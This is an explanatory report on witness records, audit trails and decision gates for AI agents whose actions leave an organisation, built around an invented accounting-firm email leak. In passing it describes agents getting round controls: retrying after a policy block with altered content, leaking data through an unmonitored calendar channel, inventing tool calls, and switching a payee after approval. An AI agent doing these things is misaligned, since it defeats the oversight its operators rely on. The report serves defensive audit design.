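# Witness Records and Audit Trails for AI Actions at Institutional Boundaries

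## What is a witness record, and what is it for?

A witness record is evidence about a single action by an AI system, and it links that action to the decision that allowed it. Such records matter for actions that have effects outside the organisation running the system (a payment, a published file, an email to a stranger) and for changes that give the system new power to take such actions later. Auditors, investigators, regulators and courts use the records afterwards, as do people who received messages that should not have been sent. Much of the literature dates from 2026 and concerns AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them send messages, move money or delete files without a person approving each step.

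Suppose an accounting firm has a document agent that can read client folders and email files from them to people outside the firm. An employee asks it to send one client's year-end papers to that client's lawyer. The agent reads the folder, picks four files, writes a cover note and sends them at 14:02. The next day the lawyer complains that one of the files is a payroll list, with the salaries of people who didn't know it was being sent. The firm now needs to find out what happened and who allowed it, and it needs evidence for both answers.

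The case is invented, but Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from nearly the same one in *Auditable Agents*. They judge that nobody can answer such questions with confidence for most agent systems now in use. Usually a log exists but lacks the necessary detail. In one version of their case, the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the content and tried again, and a human approved the second attempt. Suppose the log holds only two entries, one for reading the records and one for sending the email. Both are true, but they don't help an auditor decide whether the send was routine or a way round the rule.

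### Log, audit trail, receipt, witness record

The *institution* is the organisation whose actions need explaining, together with its agents, tools, credentials and policies. In the example, it is the accounting firm and not the agent alone. *AI Space Physics* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), which supplies a formal vocabulary for the subject, counts a component as inside the institution only if the institution can set policy for it, stop it, and guarantee records of its effects on the outside. The document agent would qualify, but the commercial mail provider that carries the message would not, because the firm cannot stop it. The *boundary* is the edge of this controlled area. One component must allow, reject or quarantine each action that crosses the boundary. Romanchuk and Bondar call this component the membrane, and this report calls it the *decision gate*.

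A *log* is a file to which software adds an entry whenever certain events occur. The entry need not mention permission. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, define an *audit trail* as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events, such as a new model version or a changed setting, to the approvals, waivers and responsible people behind them. A *receipt* is a signed record of an action that someone other than the actor holds or can fetch. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, wants the service that receives an agent's call to write the receipt, because an agent that misbehaves may also produce the log of its misbehaviour. A *witness record* is a stored record that ties one decision of the gate to one specific action.

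For the email to the lawyer, the four would differ roughly like this:

| Record | What it would hold | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Mail tool called at 14:02, recipient's address, status "sent" | Which files went, under which rule, and whether anyone approved |
| Audit trail | The model version and settings in use that week; the manager who approved outgoing mail for the agent, and on what conditions | Whether this email met the conditions |
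| Receipt | A signed statement by the lawyer's mail service that it received this message with these attachments | Why the firm's system let the message go |
| Witness record | The gate's decision to allow this message to this recipient, fingerprints of the four files, the version of the policy in force | Whether the policy was any good, and whether other emails went out with no record |

Real systems mix these, and the sources differ on the names. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents while they run, uses "receipt" for what is effectively a witness record. It must contain the action, the identities behind it, the decision, the policy that matched and any human approver. In *RFC 9943 SCITT Architecture* (2026), a specification for ledgers of signed statements, the ledger service issues a receipt after registering someone's statement,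 a step the document compares to notarization.

Sources agree more on what the record of a decision should keep together. *Towards ProofWeave* (2026) combines what the agent was trying to do, what the control decided, and a snapshot of the policy at that moment, which organisations typically store separately. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds the whole chain of delegation. In the example, the agent sent the email at an employee's request, so a record that names only the agent omits the person an investigator would want to talk to first.

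In Romanchuk and Bondar's model, a witness record differs from a very good log because an action must have the record to be valid. An action that crosses the boundary without one is "model-invalid, not merely unlogged". Similarly, in many legal systems a will that nobody witnessed is void.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the model. A court can refuse to give effect to an invalid will, but the payroll list is still in the lawyer's inbox even if the model's rules make the email invalid. Romanchuk and Bondar accept this. Their laws define when it makes sense to speak of governing an institution, and they do not claim that real deployments obey those laws. This leaves open what calling an email "invalid" achieves.

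It achieves two things, I think it fair to infer from the model.

Engineers must make the gate the only way out and hold the email until its record exists. *Janus* (2026), a working system that sits between an agent and its tools, follows that rule by holding an action back until the record of the permitting decision is safely in an append-only log. Under ordinary logging, an investigator can learn very little from a missing entry for the 14:02 email because, as Theodoro (2026) points out in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, ordinary monitoring software loses entries even without an adversary. But if the firm has claimed that no email leaves without a record, a delivered email with no record shows that either the email bypassed the gate or its record has since disappeared, and the firm has to explain which.

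### The account that a record serves

The important word there is "explain", which has a fairly exact meaning in political theory. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European government, Bovens complains that "accountability" has become a name for anything good about an institution. He proposes a narrow definition instead, a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not be formal sanctions or be imposed by the forum itself, so an ombudsman who can only publish a finding still counts as a forum.

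In the example, the actor is the firm, and the forum might be the client, a data protection authority or a court. The lawyer's complaint starts the process, but the people on the payroll list have a stronger claim to an answer, and they may not know there is anything to ask about.

A witness record helps with the opening stage of this relationship, in which the actor informs the forum about its conduct. It also helps with the questioning, because the forum can check the firm's answers against a record made at the time. It does little for the rest of the relationship. Suppose the record shows that the gate let the message through under a rule allowing "year-end papers" to go to a client's lawyer. Somebody at the firm would still have to justify counting a payroll list as a year-end paper. The record also doesn't explain why the agent picked that file. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this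 limit for audit trails in general, which establish a sequence of events but not that one event caused another.

Publishing the records would not be enough for accountability either. Bovens treats transparency only as a precondition, because open files do not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise them. Nian and colleagues set a lower standard, under which a system is accountable when an auditor can determine whether it complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, and auditing is the process of doing it. Their definition suits engineers because they can test a system against it, but it omits the forum's power to act on the findings. Bovens's wider relation is the better guide to what a record is for, and it shows how much accountability depends on what a forum does with the record.

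*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) applies the same model to algorithmic systems. It separates records *from* a system, which describe how it actually ran, from records *about* it, such as risk assessments and staff manuals. A witness record comes from the system but refers to the policy in force, which is a record about it. The paper also warns that record-keeping changes the workplace it describes, and its survey of 100 practitioners found employees resisting record-keeping. This concern applies to witness records too, because a full record of the lawyer's email names the employee who requested the email and may reveal the client's affairs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends different views for different readers. An auditor would see policy versions and the scope of the agent's credentials, while an affected person would see only the action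 that involved them, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the available remedy.

### Hashes and signatures

Witness records rely mainly on two cryptographic tools. The first is the *cryptographic hash*, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same string. The witness record can therefore hold the hash instead of the payroll list, and anyone who later has the file from the lawyer's inbox can compute its hash and check whether the two match.

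A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a private key. The signer keeps this key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. If a single character changes, the check fails. The signature is not evidence that the message is true, because a firm can also sign a false record.

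Some designs replace the signature with a keyed hash, which takes less computation and uses one secret key both to make the code and to check it. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses keyed hashes to catch language models that invent tool calls. The runtime, meaning the software around the model, executes each call, hashes the input and output, and adds a code made with a key that the model never sees. The model therefore cannot produce a valid receipt for an email search that never ran. This protects the firm against its own model but doesn't help the lawyer, because whoever holds the key could have made the receipt at any time. Figuera objects for this reason that such receipts are no defence against a dishonest operator.

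### Where the idea comes from

Both halves of the witness record, the gate and the evidence, appear in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial that set out eight design principles for secure systems. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. The decision gate applies this principle to an institution's dealings with the outside.

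Saltzer and Schroeder had much less confidence in such evidence. They describe "compromise recording", the idea that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes stand in for preventing it. Their example is a flimsy filing cabinet with a strong padlock, which a thief can break into but not without leaving visible damage. They wrote that computers rarely provide this kind of evidence, because a break-in usually causes no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo any traces stored on the machine.

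Some twenty years later, Schneier and Kelsey gave a partial answer in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, a conference paper that grew into the journal article *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). They consider a machine that has to keep a log although an attacker may one day seize it. In their scheme, the machine replaces its secret key after every entry and destroys the old one, so an attacker who takes over cannot read earlier entries, and a trusted second machine can detect any changes to them. They acknowledge that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent it, and that after the takeover the attacker can make the machine write anything. If someone had seized the accounting firm's server at noon, the morning's entries would still be good evidence, but the entry for 14:02 would not.

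Work on language models then changed what people wanted from the log. In a scenario by Ojewale and colleagues, a bank's chatbot steers a customer to a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable. The bank needs to know which version of the model was live, with what settings, and who had approved it, but the answers are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They propose recording human approvals and waivers in the same trail as the technical events. Most of these approvals concern a dataset, a release or a wider rollout, though. At the accounting firm, they would show who allowed the agent to send outside mail, but not whether anyone approved the email the lawyer is asking about.

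In March 2026, Romanchuk and Bondar applied the decision to each individual action. They credit mediation to Saltzer and Schroeder and claim no novelty for it. *Janus* cites existing software that already records a decision before acting on it, though not in a form meant for outsiders to check. Romanchuk and Bondar add that an action isn't valid without a record, and they require one even when nothing outside has changed yet, as when the firm first connects its agent to a mail account. They state the requirement as a small set of formal laws, but say that an institution can satisfy all of them and still be unsafe. For example, a gate could approve every payroll list and faithfully record each approval.

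### Three meanings of "witness"

These papers use "witness" in different senses, which makes them confusing to read side by side. Romanchuk and Bondar use it for the record itself. In the literature on public logs, a witness is a party that signs the current state of a log so that the log's operator cannot show different histories to different readers. Figuera traces that usage to a 2016 protocol called CoSi, and also calls every service that an agent contacts a witness. Theodoro, who estimates how many actions went unrecorded, uses the word for any log that recorded some of the actions, and considers several incomplete logs better than one.

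Below, *witness record* means the record that ties a decision to an action. A party that signs the state of a log is a *cosigner*, Theodoro's witnesses are called *logs*, and a party that records the action outside the control of both the agent and its operator is an *independent writer*. The last distinction matters most, because in everyday speech a witness is a third party. Figuera describes Mesopotamian contracts from about 3000 BCE on which named third parties pressed their own seals into the clay. A witness record need not be written by a third party. In Romanchuk and Bondar's model, the gate that writes it belongs to the institution under examination.

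## Which AI actions need a witness record?

The accounting firm's agent opened a folder, read its files and drafted a note before the email went out at 14:02. Romanchuk and Bondar would require a record of the email and of the earlier step that gave the agent its mail account, but generally not of the reading and drafting.

To sort actions in this way, an institution has to know the routes by which they can reach the outside or add to what its agents can do there. Romanchuk and Bondar list eight channels, shown here with invented examples:

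| Channel | Example at the accounting firm |
|---|---|
| Network | The agent calls a tax authority's web service |
| Shared files | It saves a draft in a folder that the client can open |
| Execution | It runs a script on a client's server |
| Money | It pays a supplier's invoice |
| Deployment | It publishes a new version of the client website |
| Communication | It emails the lawyer |
| Spawning | It starts a second agent to sort receipts |
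| Connecting | It links itself to a client's bank feed |

The channels overlap (an email also travels over a network), but this is harmless because the list only has to be complete. The gate can't just open or close a whole channel, though. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that letting an agent reach a payments service doesn't determine which payments it may make. The gate has to check the amount and payee of each payment.

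A simpler approach is to label the important actions in advance. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) does this to decide when a human must approve an action, and its examples are sending email, paying, deleting and granting access. Such a list is easy to check and to explain to staff. But it has to include every important action, and Oswal and Cadeddu argue that nobody can list them all for agents, because a model picks its actions at run time from whatever tools the customer has supplied. Romanchuk and Bondar define the effects instead of naming the actions, but they still need a complete list of channels, which may be nearly as hard to get.

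### Three kinds of effect

A *first-order effect* is a change in the world outside the institution, such as a sent email or a payment. The test is what happened, not what the institution recorded, so a sent email counts even if it is missing from the institution's dashboard.

The other two kinds are second-order, meaning they make more possible but haven't yet changed anything outside. *Structural expansion* adds tools, credentials, agents, or links between agents. *Policy expansion* changes the rules so that existing agents and tools can do more.

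An action is boundary-relevant if at least one of the three applies. With s for the state before the action and s′ for the state after it, the formula is:

```
ExternalEffect(act, s, s′) = Commit_ext(act, s, s′)
                             ∨ StructuralExpand(s → s′)
                             ∨ PolicyExpand_H(s → s′)
```

The symbol ∨ means "or", and `Commit_ext` is true when the action changes the outside state. The three parts work as tags, and one action can carry several. Structural expansion has a blunt definition:

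```
StructuralExpand(s → s′) = caps(s′) ≠ caps(s) ∨ tools(s′) ≠ tools(s)
                           ∨ V(s′) ≠ V(s) ∨ E(s′) ≠ E(s)
```

Here `caps` is the set of capabilities (including credentials), V is the set of running agents and other runtimes, and E is the set of links between them. The formula tests for any difference, so removing a tool also counts as "expansion".

Policy expansion has a much narrower definition:

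```
PolicyExpand_H(s → s′) = CoreEq(s, s′) ∧ Reach_H(s′; A′) ⊋ Reach_H(s; A)
```

A and A′ are the policies before and after the change. `Reach_H` is the set of all sequences of outside effects that the agents could produce within H steps while obeying the policy. The symbol ⊋ means the new set must contain everything in the old one and at least one more sequence. `CoreEq` requires that the institution's internal state, the outside state, the budget and the topology (the running agents and their links) stay the same. The store of witness records may grow, since recording the policy change adds to it.

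AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway that Amazon's cloud business sells for checking agents' tool calls. In its example, a shop's agent may give bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except on limited-edition products. Somebody then adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. This allows more discounts, although the longer rule looks stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items used to be refused a discount and now gets one. Nothing else about the shop has changed, and every order that qualified before still qualifies. Under the formula, this edit needs a record when somebody makes it, even if no such order ever arrives.

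The horizon H can affect when a firm gets a record. Suppose a new rule lets an agent request a credential, and the agent could make its first payment with it four steps later. If H is 3, that payment lies outside both sets and the rule change gets no tag. The firm would get a record only later, when the credential arrives and counts as structural expansion. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that policy expansion depends on the settings an institution declares, so an investigator needs to know H before drawing conclusions from a missing record.

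### The payment connector

Romanchuk and Bondar give the example of an agent that starts with no way to make payments and no credential for deploying software. It installs a privileged payment connector and attaches a deployment credential, but does nothing visible because it makes no outside call with either.

The installation changes nothing that outsiders can observe, so `Commit_ext` is false. It leaves the policy unchanged, so `PolicyExpand_H` is also false. But it changes both the agent's tools and its capabilities, so `StructuralExpand` is true. One true condition is enough to require a decision from the gate, and the record must exist before the agent gets its new powers. Romanchuk and Bondar observe that many organisations would treat the same event as routine configuration that doesn't need reporting.

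A record of the connector's installation may be useful even if the gate checks every payment and will record the first real one. Installation raises the question of whether this agent should be able to pay anyone at all. Checking only individual payments may never raise that question, because each invoice can look reasonable. New tools may also open routes that the gate doesn't yet monitor. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) notes that agents' tools may appear, change or disappear while the system is running, and calls for a privileged admission step that sets each new tool's permissions and audit rules before anyone uses it. A record of the connector's installation would document that step.

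Other designers have reached similar conclusions about rules. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy and requires approval to expand it.

### What counts as inside

Whether something has left the institution depends on which components count as inside it. Romanchuk and Bondar's three conditions for being *inside* are policy control, stop control (which includes revoking a component's powers) and witness coverage. A component that the institution relies on but that doesn't meet all three is *boundary-coupled*, and anything that passes between it and the institution crosses the boundary.

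An agent that the accounting firm runs on its own servers can qualify, but owning the servers isn't enough. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a kill switch for stop control. Their gate checks it at every authorisation, so a revoked agent loses its powers at its next action rather than when its credential expires. This works only for agents that request authorisation from the gate. If an employee starts an agent on a firm laptop with a personal login, the firm owns the hardware but may fail all three conditions.

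A rented model, which the firm reaches through a provider's API, is boundary-coupled. The firm can choose what to send and can stop sending it, but it can't guarantee a record of what the provider does with the data. The rest of the agent can still be inside the boundary. AWS points out that a language model cannot affect the outside world directly, because separate software has to turn its output into tool calls. If the firm controls that software, it can treat the rented model's output as outside suggestions that still have to pass the gate.

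That argument fails when the provider also runs the tools. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found that browser agents are highly autonomous and offer limited ways to intervene during a task. The survey included no experimental testing, so the actual controls may be better or worse than it suggests. But a firm that can't interrupt an agent lacks stop control, even if its contract says otherwise.

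A contractor's agent would normally be boundary-coupled too, since the classification depends on who controls the agent, not who employs its developers. The contractor writes the agent's policy, and the firm can cancel its login but cannot switch it off. Issuing the login needs a record for structural expansion because it creates a new credential and a new link. Sending the agent a draft to review is a first-order effect. Zhou and Zhang likewise treat delegated review as a separate decision, because permission to read a document need not include permission to pass it on. The agent might not be boundary-coupled if the contractor let the firm set its rules, gave the firm a working off switch and sent every action through the firm's gate.

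### Hard cases

The table applies the formulas to the examples so far and to four harder cases.

| Change | Outside state changes | Structural expansion | Policy expansion | Record required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent installs a payment connector | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shop narrows the exception to its discount rule | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Firm removes an unused tool | No | Yes | No | Yes |
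| Firm raises an agent's budget and changes nothing else | No | No | No | No |
| Firm loosens a rule in the same step as the agent's internal state changes | No | No | No | No |
| New policy swaps some possible actions for others | No | No | No | No |
| Agent reads a confidential file and sends nothing | No | No | No | No |

All four hard cases escape the tags.

Suppose the firm raises its agent's spending limit from £500 to £5,000. No money moves, and the tools stay the same. Although the agent can now do much more, the change does not satisfy the formula for policy expansion, because `CoreEq` requires the budget to stay the same.

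The result also depends on where an engineer stores the limit. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for agent permissions in which usage limits are part of the permissions themselves. In one of its test applications, an agent may send a report once. Raising that limit keeps every legitimate task working but also allows a second approved send. Romanchuk and Bondar's formula would tag this change because the limit is part of the policy, but would not tag it if the same number were stored in a separate budget. Such changes are ordinary maintenance. For example, the paper cites an open-source app builder that doubled its agent's free-message quota in a single code change.

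`CoreEq` also fails if the internal state changes in the same step as the policy. This can happen without anyone intending to hide the policy change. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found two proposals that update the policy at run time based on a user's choices to allow or deny actions, without a way for the user to prevent or reverse the update. When the user clicks "allow", the waiting agent will probably resume with new information in its memory. If the system updates the policy and the agent's memory in one step, the looser policy gets no tag. Bundling a policy change with an outside effect or a new tool wouldn't hide it in this way, because those have their own tags. Of the four things that `CoreEq` holds fixed, only the internal state and the budget have no tag.

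The formula counts a policy change as an expansion only if the new policy keeps everything the old one allowed, so a policy that permits a dangerous new action but forbids a trivial old one doesn't qualify. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that sorts policy changes into equivalent, more permissive, less permissive and incomparable (each version allows something the other doesn't). Only "more permissive" matches Romanchuk and Bondar's definition of an expansion.

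Swaps can also happen by accident. In an example from Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The system searches its permissions in order, and the permission for B comes first. Somebody then widens the B permission to cover either object. If the agent now deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission, so it can no longer delete B but can delete A a second time. Although the edit only widened a permission, the policy now allows a deletion it previously forbade, and the formula requires no record of the change.

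These three gaps look repairable. A better test would hold the state fixed at s′ and check whether the new policy allows any sequence of actions that the old one didn't. That would cover both swaps and bundled changes. Just dropping `CoreEq` would make ordinary work count as expansion, since an agent that has finished drafting an email is one step closer to sending it. Budgets could have a separate tag for any increase. AWS already offers a similar check, which looks for new access when somebody updates a policy, but it compares permissions and would need extending to sequences of actions like the two deletions.

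**Reading without sending.** This omission looks deliberate. Romanchuk and Bondar separate internal work from the actions an institution must account for to outsiders, and recording every file read would mean recording nearly everything an agent does. But a read can change what should happen next. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, an agent that has read confidential material may lose the right to send messages that would otherwise be allowed. The gate can enforce such a rule only if it is given information about the read, so the record of the later email has to list the read among its inputs, even though the read gets no record of its own.

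Reading without sending is also less common than it seems. Zhou and Zhang point out that processing a document with a hosted service transfers its contents to that service. If the accounting firm's agent runs on a model hosted by another company, the payroll list left the firm when the agent read it, some time before 14:02. Under a strict interpretation, that transfer was a first-order effect and needed a record.

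Zhou and Zhang raise another awkward case, a tool that starts forwarding data elsewhere while its name and arguments stay the same. The set of tools looks unchanged, so structural expansion doesn't apply. Some systems require providers to sign each version of a tool's definition, but this would only expose the change if the tool's description changed too.

### The price of tagging too much

By contrast, the definition of structural expansion errs by covering too much. Romanchuk and Bondar admit that it will catch reconfigurations that give nobody any new power, but they defend this as deliberate. They think the basic rule should be cautious and that serious changes should be sorted from harmless ones in day-to-day operations. Caution makes sense because a reviewer can ignore a surplus record but can't recover one that nobody made.

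Romanchuk and Bondar offer a score for sorting changes, defined as the estimated increase in the maximum risk-weighted outside activity that the agents could produce within the horizon, divided by the estimated maximum before the change (or by 1, if that maximum is less than 1). A rise from 20 to 30 would score 0.5, and renaming a tool should score 0. The exact maximum may be impossible to compute, so in practice the estimate covers only strategies up to some level of complexity, and Romanchuk and Bondar expect mistakes near any threshold.

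The score could detect the raised budget that the tags miss. It compares the two states under the same policy, so a bigger budget that allows more payments should raise it. For the same reason, a change of policy alone doesn't affect the score. But a high score doesn't create a duty to record anything, so the raised budget can still go unrecorded.

Cautious recording produces more records when the system reorganises itself often. Oswal and Cadeddu note that an agent may exist only for the length of one task. A job that starts and stops ten such agents changes the set of running agents twenty times. That could mean twenty records before anything leaves the firm, and people have limited time to review them.

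This caution is hard to reconcile with the narrow definition of policy expansion. If a harmless renamed tool warrants a record as a precaution, a tenfold increase in a spending limit should too.

### A channel that nobody listed

Even perfect definitions would apply only to the channels an institution has thought of. Romanchuk and Bondar address this in their first scope condition, SC1, which requires the list of channels to include every path by which an action could have a first-order or second-order effect. If the list omits one, any claim of coverage is invalid.

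A coverage claim is about every action, so a single exception makes it false, even if the firm has missed only one route out of many. The records also won't show that the exception exists. Suppose the accounting firm's gate checks all outgoing email, but nobody has thought about the calendar. The *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* notes that a calendar invitation also carries details outside. If the agent invites the lawyer to a meeting and pastes the salaries into the description, the firm's witness records will look the same as if the agent had sent nothing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary agent logs, which can omit a violation and look the same as if none had occurred.

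Oswal and Cadeddu offer a partial remedy. Their gate refuses any action that nobody has defined and records the attempt, so that an operator can decide whether to add the action to the policy. It records the parameters' names but not their values, to avoid storing data that nobody has classified. Repeated attempts at the same type of action share one entry, because a refused agent may retry endlessly and fill the table. This helps only with unfamiliar actions that reach the gate, so it would miss the calendar invitation if the calendar tool never consults the gate. AWS's gateway has the same limit, because it enforces policy only on the tool traffic routed through it.

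A firm that isn't sure its list is complete can make a smaller claim, such as that every email sent through its mail gateway has a record. This claim would still need evidence, but an overlooked calendar wouldn't make it false. It would be less useful to the people on the payroll list, who want to know whether their salary details left the firm by any route.

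## How is a record tied to one decision and one action?

Suppose the accounting firm did record the 14:02 email and hands the record to an investigator. The investigator needs to know that it describes this email, and the decision that let it out, and no other. Romanchuk and Bondar put the requirement into their first law, which they call P-1:

```
ExternalEffect(act, s, s′) ⇒ ∃ d ∈ D, w ∈ W : Decide(d, act) ∧ WitnessBind(w, d, act)
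```

For every boundary-relevant action, the gate must make a decision d, and a record w must bind d to that action. D is the set of possible decisions (ALLOW, REJECT and QUARANTINE), and W is the set of all witness records.

The difficult part is `WitnessBind(w, d, act)`. Romanchuk and Bondar explain it only as a record binding a decision to a concrete instance of an action, and they leave the contents of the record to engineers. Their formula also lets one record serve two actions. A note that reads "document agent, email to client's lawyer, allowed" would fit the 14:02 email, and it would fit another one at 14:10 with different files. To rule this out, the law needs an extra condition, that no record binds more than one decision or more than one action:

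```
WitnessBind(w, d, act) ∧ WitnessBind(w, d′, act′) ⇒ d = d′ ∧ act = act′
```

### What the record has to contain

An engineer can test a proposed record by looking for another email that it would fit equally well. For the document agent, a record that passes might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
{
  "record_id":    "wr-2208",
  "action_id":    "mail-0931",
  "agent":        "document-agent/3.2",
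  "requested_by": "employee:okafor",
  "action":       "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": ["lawyer@lawfirm.example"], "cc": [], "bcc": [],
    "subject_and_body_sha256": "5c1e...a8",
    "attachments_sha256": ["a41f...09", "07bd...e2", "e930...5c", "6b2c...71"]
  },
  "policy":     {"name": "outgoing-mail", "version": 7, "sha256": "d80a...13"},
  "inputs": {
    "recipient_role": "client's lawyer",
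    "file_labels": ["year-end paper", "year-end paper",
                    "year-end paper", "year-end paper"]
  },
  "grant":      {"id": "g-118", "issuer": "authorisation-server"},
  "decision":   "ALLOW",
  "decided_at": "2026-02-10T14:02:06Z",
  "decided_by": "mail-gate-1",
  "signature":  "..."
}
```

The attachment hashes tie this record to an email that included the payroll list, whose hash is the fourth one listed. Without them, the record would also fit an email without the list. The record also needs the empty `cc` and `bcc` lists, because without those fields a reader couldn't tell whether somebody received a blind copy.

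The `action_id` distinguishes repeated actions. An agent that retries after a timeout may send the same files to the same lawyer twice. If each message also includes its `action_id`, the investigator can match each record to one delivery.

The policy entry has a hash as well as a version number because someone could edit version 7 without changing the number. The recorded time helps establish which version was in force and whether the permission for the email was still valid.

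The `inputs` are the information to which the gate applied the policy. In this case they include a wrong label, because somebody or something had labelled the payroll list a year-end paper. The record accurately shows that the gate relied on that label, so the investigator knows to look next at how files get their labels.

The `grant` is a permission that another system holds, in this case an *authorisation server*, which issues permissions to software, often after a person has logged in and approved the request. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that auditing agents requires links of this kind, from intent through delegation and authorisation to execution, and that existing tools often capture only isolated events.

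A firm may prefer to hash the recipient's address too, to protect privacy. The record would still be tied to the action, but a reviewer without the original message could only test guesses about who received it. Everyone who computes a hash also has to write the arguments in the same format, because 1 and 1.0 are the same number but give different hashes. *The Testimony Record* (Clifford, 2026), which proposes a format for accounts of what an automated system believed and did, reports that the author's own software contained two undocumented rules for computing one hash, and that they had never agreed.

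### Three published designs

Clifford's format is an Internet-Draft, a proposal to the IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and drafts expire after six months. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is another Internet-Draft, which proposes a general logging format for agents. Neither is a standard, and Clifford knows of no one else who has implemented the Testimony Record.

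In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026), the agent cannot carry out high-risk actions itself. The agent declares what it intends to do, and a hub gives it a random identifier and a list of facts to prove. The agent then collects a signed statement, or *attestation*, for each fact from a separate service. The hub checks the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, applies a fixed policy, and either carries out the action or issues a narrow permission for it.

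The table compares what each design has for the elements of the sample record.

| Element | Sharif's log record | Clifford's decision entry | Salfeld-Nebgen's attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Agent and its version, required | Proposer, required; a human approver for high-risk actions that went ahead | The service that signs |
| Exact arguments | Hash required for a tool call, absent from a decision | No defined field | None; an identifier stands for the request |
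| Policy version | Optional reference | No defined field | None; the hub applies the policy |
| Decision | Required, in a field that also reports results | Required, separate from whether the action ran | None; the hub logs it |
| Inputs relied on | Optional hashes | Optional list of beliefs, each with its evidence | The signed facts |
| Time | Time of the event, and whether the record came before or after the action | Time of writing | Expiry time |
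| Link to permission | Optional reference to an earlier record | Reference to the approval, for high-risk actions that went ahead | The identifier |

All three are weakest at tying the record to the action's parameters. Sharif's worked example is a payment agent that transfers £500. The approval record cites version 3.2 of the payment policy and an estimated cost of £500, but it contains no hash of the payment's parameters, so it would fit a transfer to any payee. The hash appears only in the next record, which describes the completed payment and points back to the approval. If the agent had switched the payee after the approval, the second record would contain a different hash, but nothing in the first would contradict it.

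For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif requires the two records to share the same details "or a reference linking them". The second option allows this gap. Including the hash in the approval would close the gap, but somebody also has to recompute the hash from the real parameters, because Sharif's validator checks only that the required fields are present. In the same example, the hash for a sanctions check begins with the same sixteen characters as the SHA-256 of an empty file. The value is presumably a placeholder, but the validator would accept it.

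Clifford's format defines no field for the arguments. A firm may add one, but other programs that read the format must ignore fields they don't recognise. The rules for approvers are much stricter. An approver must be a human other than the party that proposed the action, and the record must state where the system got the approver's name (a login session, for instance).

Clifford surveyed eight agent frameworks and memory systems and found a need for such rules. Five of the eight handle actions and come from other developers. In four of those five, the record of an approval did not identify a person or a named role, and Clifford could not tell for the fifth. Without that identification, a run leaves the same record whether an engineer read the arguments and decided or a script approved everything.

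Salfeld-Nebgen's attestations can't be reused for another request, because each service signs the request's identifier together with its facts. But in the paper's main example, an agent wants to release new software, and the testing service signs that the tests passed with 94.2% coverage without naming the build it tested. The tests may not have been run on the code being released; that depends on what the hub stored under the identifier and whether the testing service looked it up. If each service also signed a hash of the exact code and its destination, a reviewer could check from the attestation itself whether the tests were run on the code being released.

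### Approval has to cover the arguments

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* uses an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email from its document agent. The paper turns this claim into a rule that an auditor can check, P-7. Each external email with an attachment must fall within an authorisation-server grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a logged-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out.

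Two of the agent's emails from March 2026 show how the records settle the matter:

| Record, and who writes it | Email tx-19, 4 March | Email tx-23, 6 March |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log (the agent) | Names grant g-5531, the recipient and the file's hash | Names no grant; holds a confirmation in the agent's chat window by the user "alvarez" |
| Grant log (authorisation server) | Alvarez approved g-5531 at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and hash | No grant covers the message |
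| Delivery log (mail gateway) | Delivery to that recipient at 10:02:15, with a matching hash | Delivery to a press address, with a matching hash |
| Finding | Meets P-7 | Violates P-7 |

For tx-19, the gateway computed its own hash of the attachment, so the match connects the file Alvarez approved to the file that left the firm without relying on the agent's description.

The finding on tx-23 depends on a missing grant, so it holds only if the server's log is complete for the period. Another email in the case, tx-31, shows what happens otherwise. The agent's log names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other logs, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. A grant may once have existed, so the auditor can't say whether tx-31 broke the rule. (A further email is missing from the agent's log altogether, which is a problem of coverage.)

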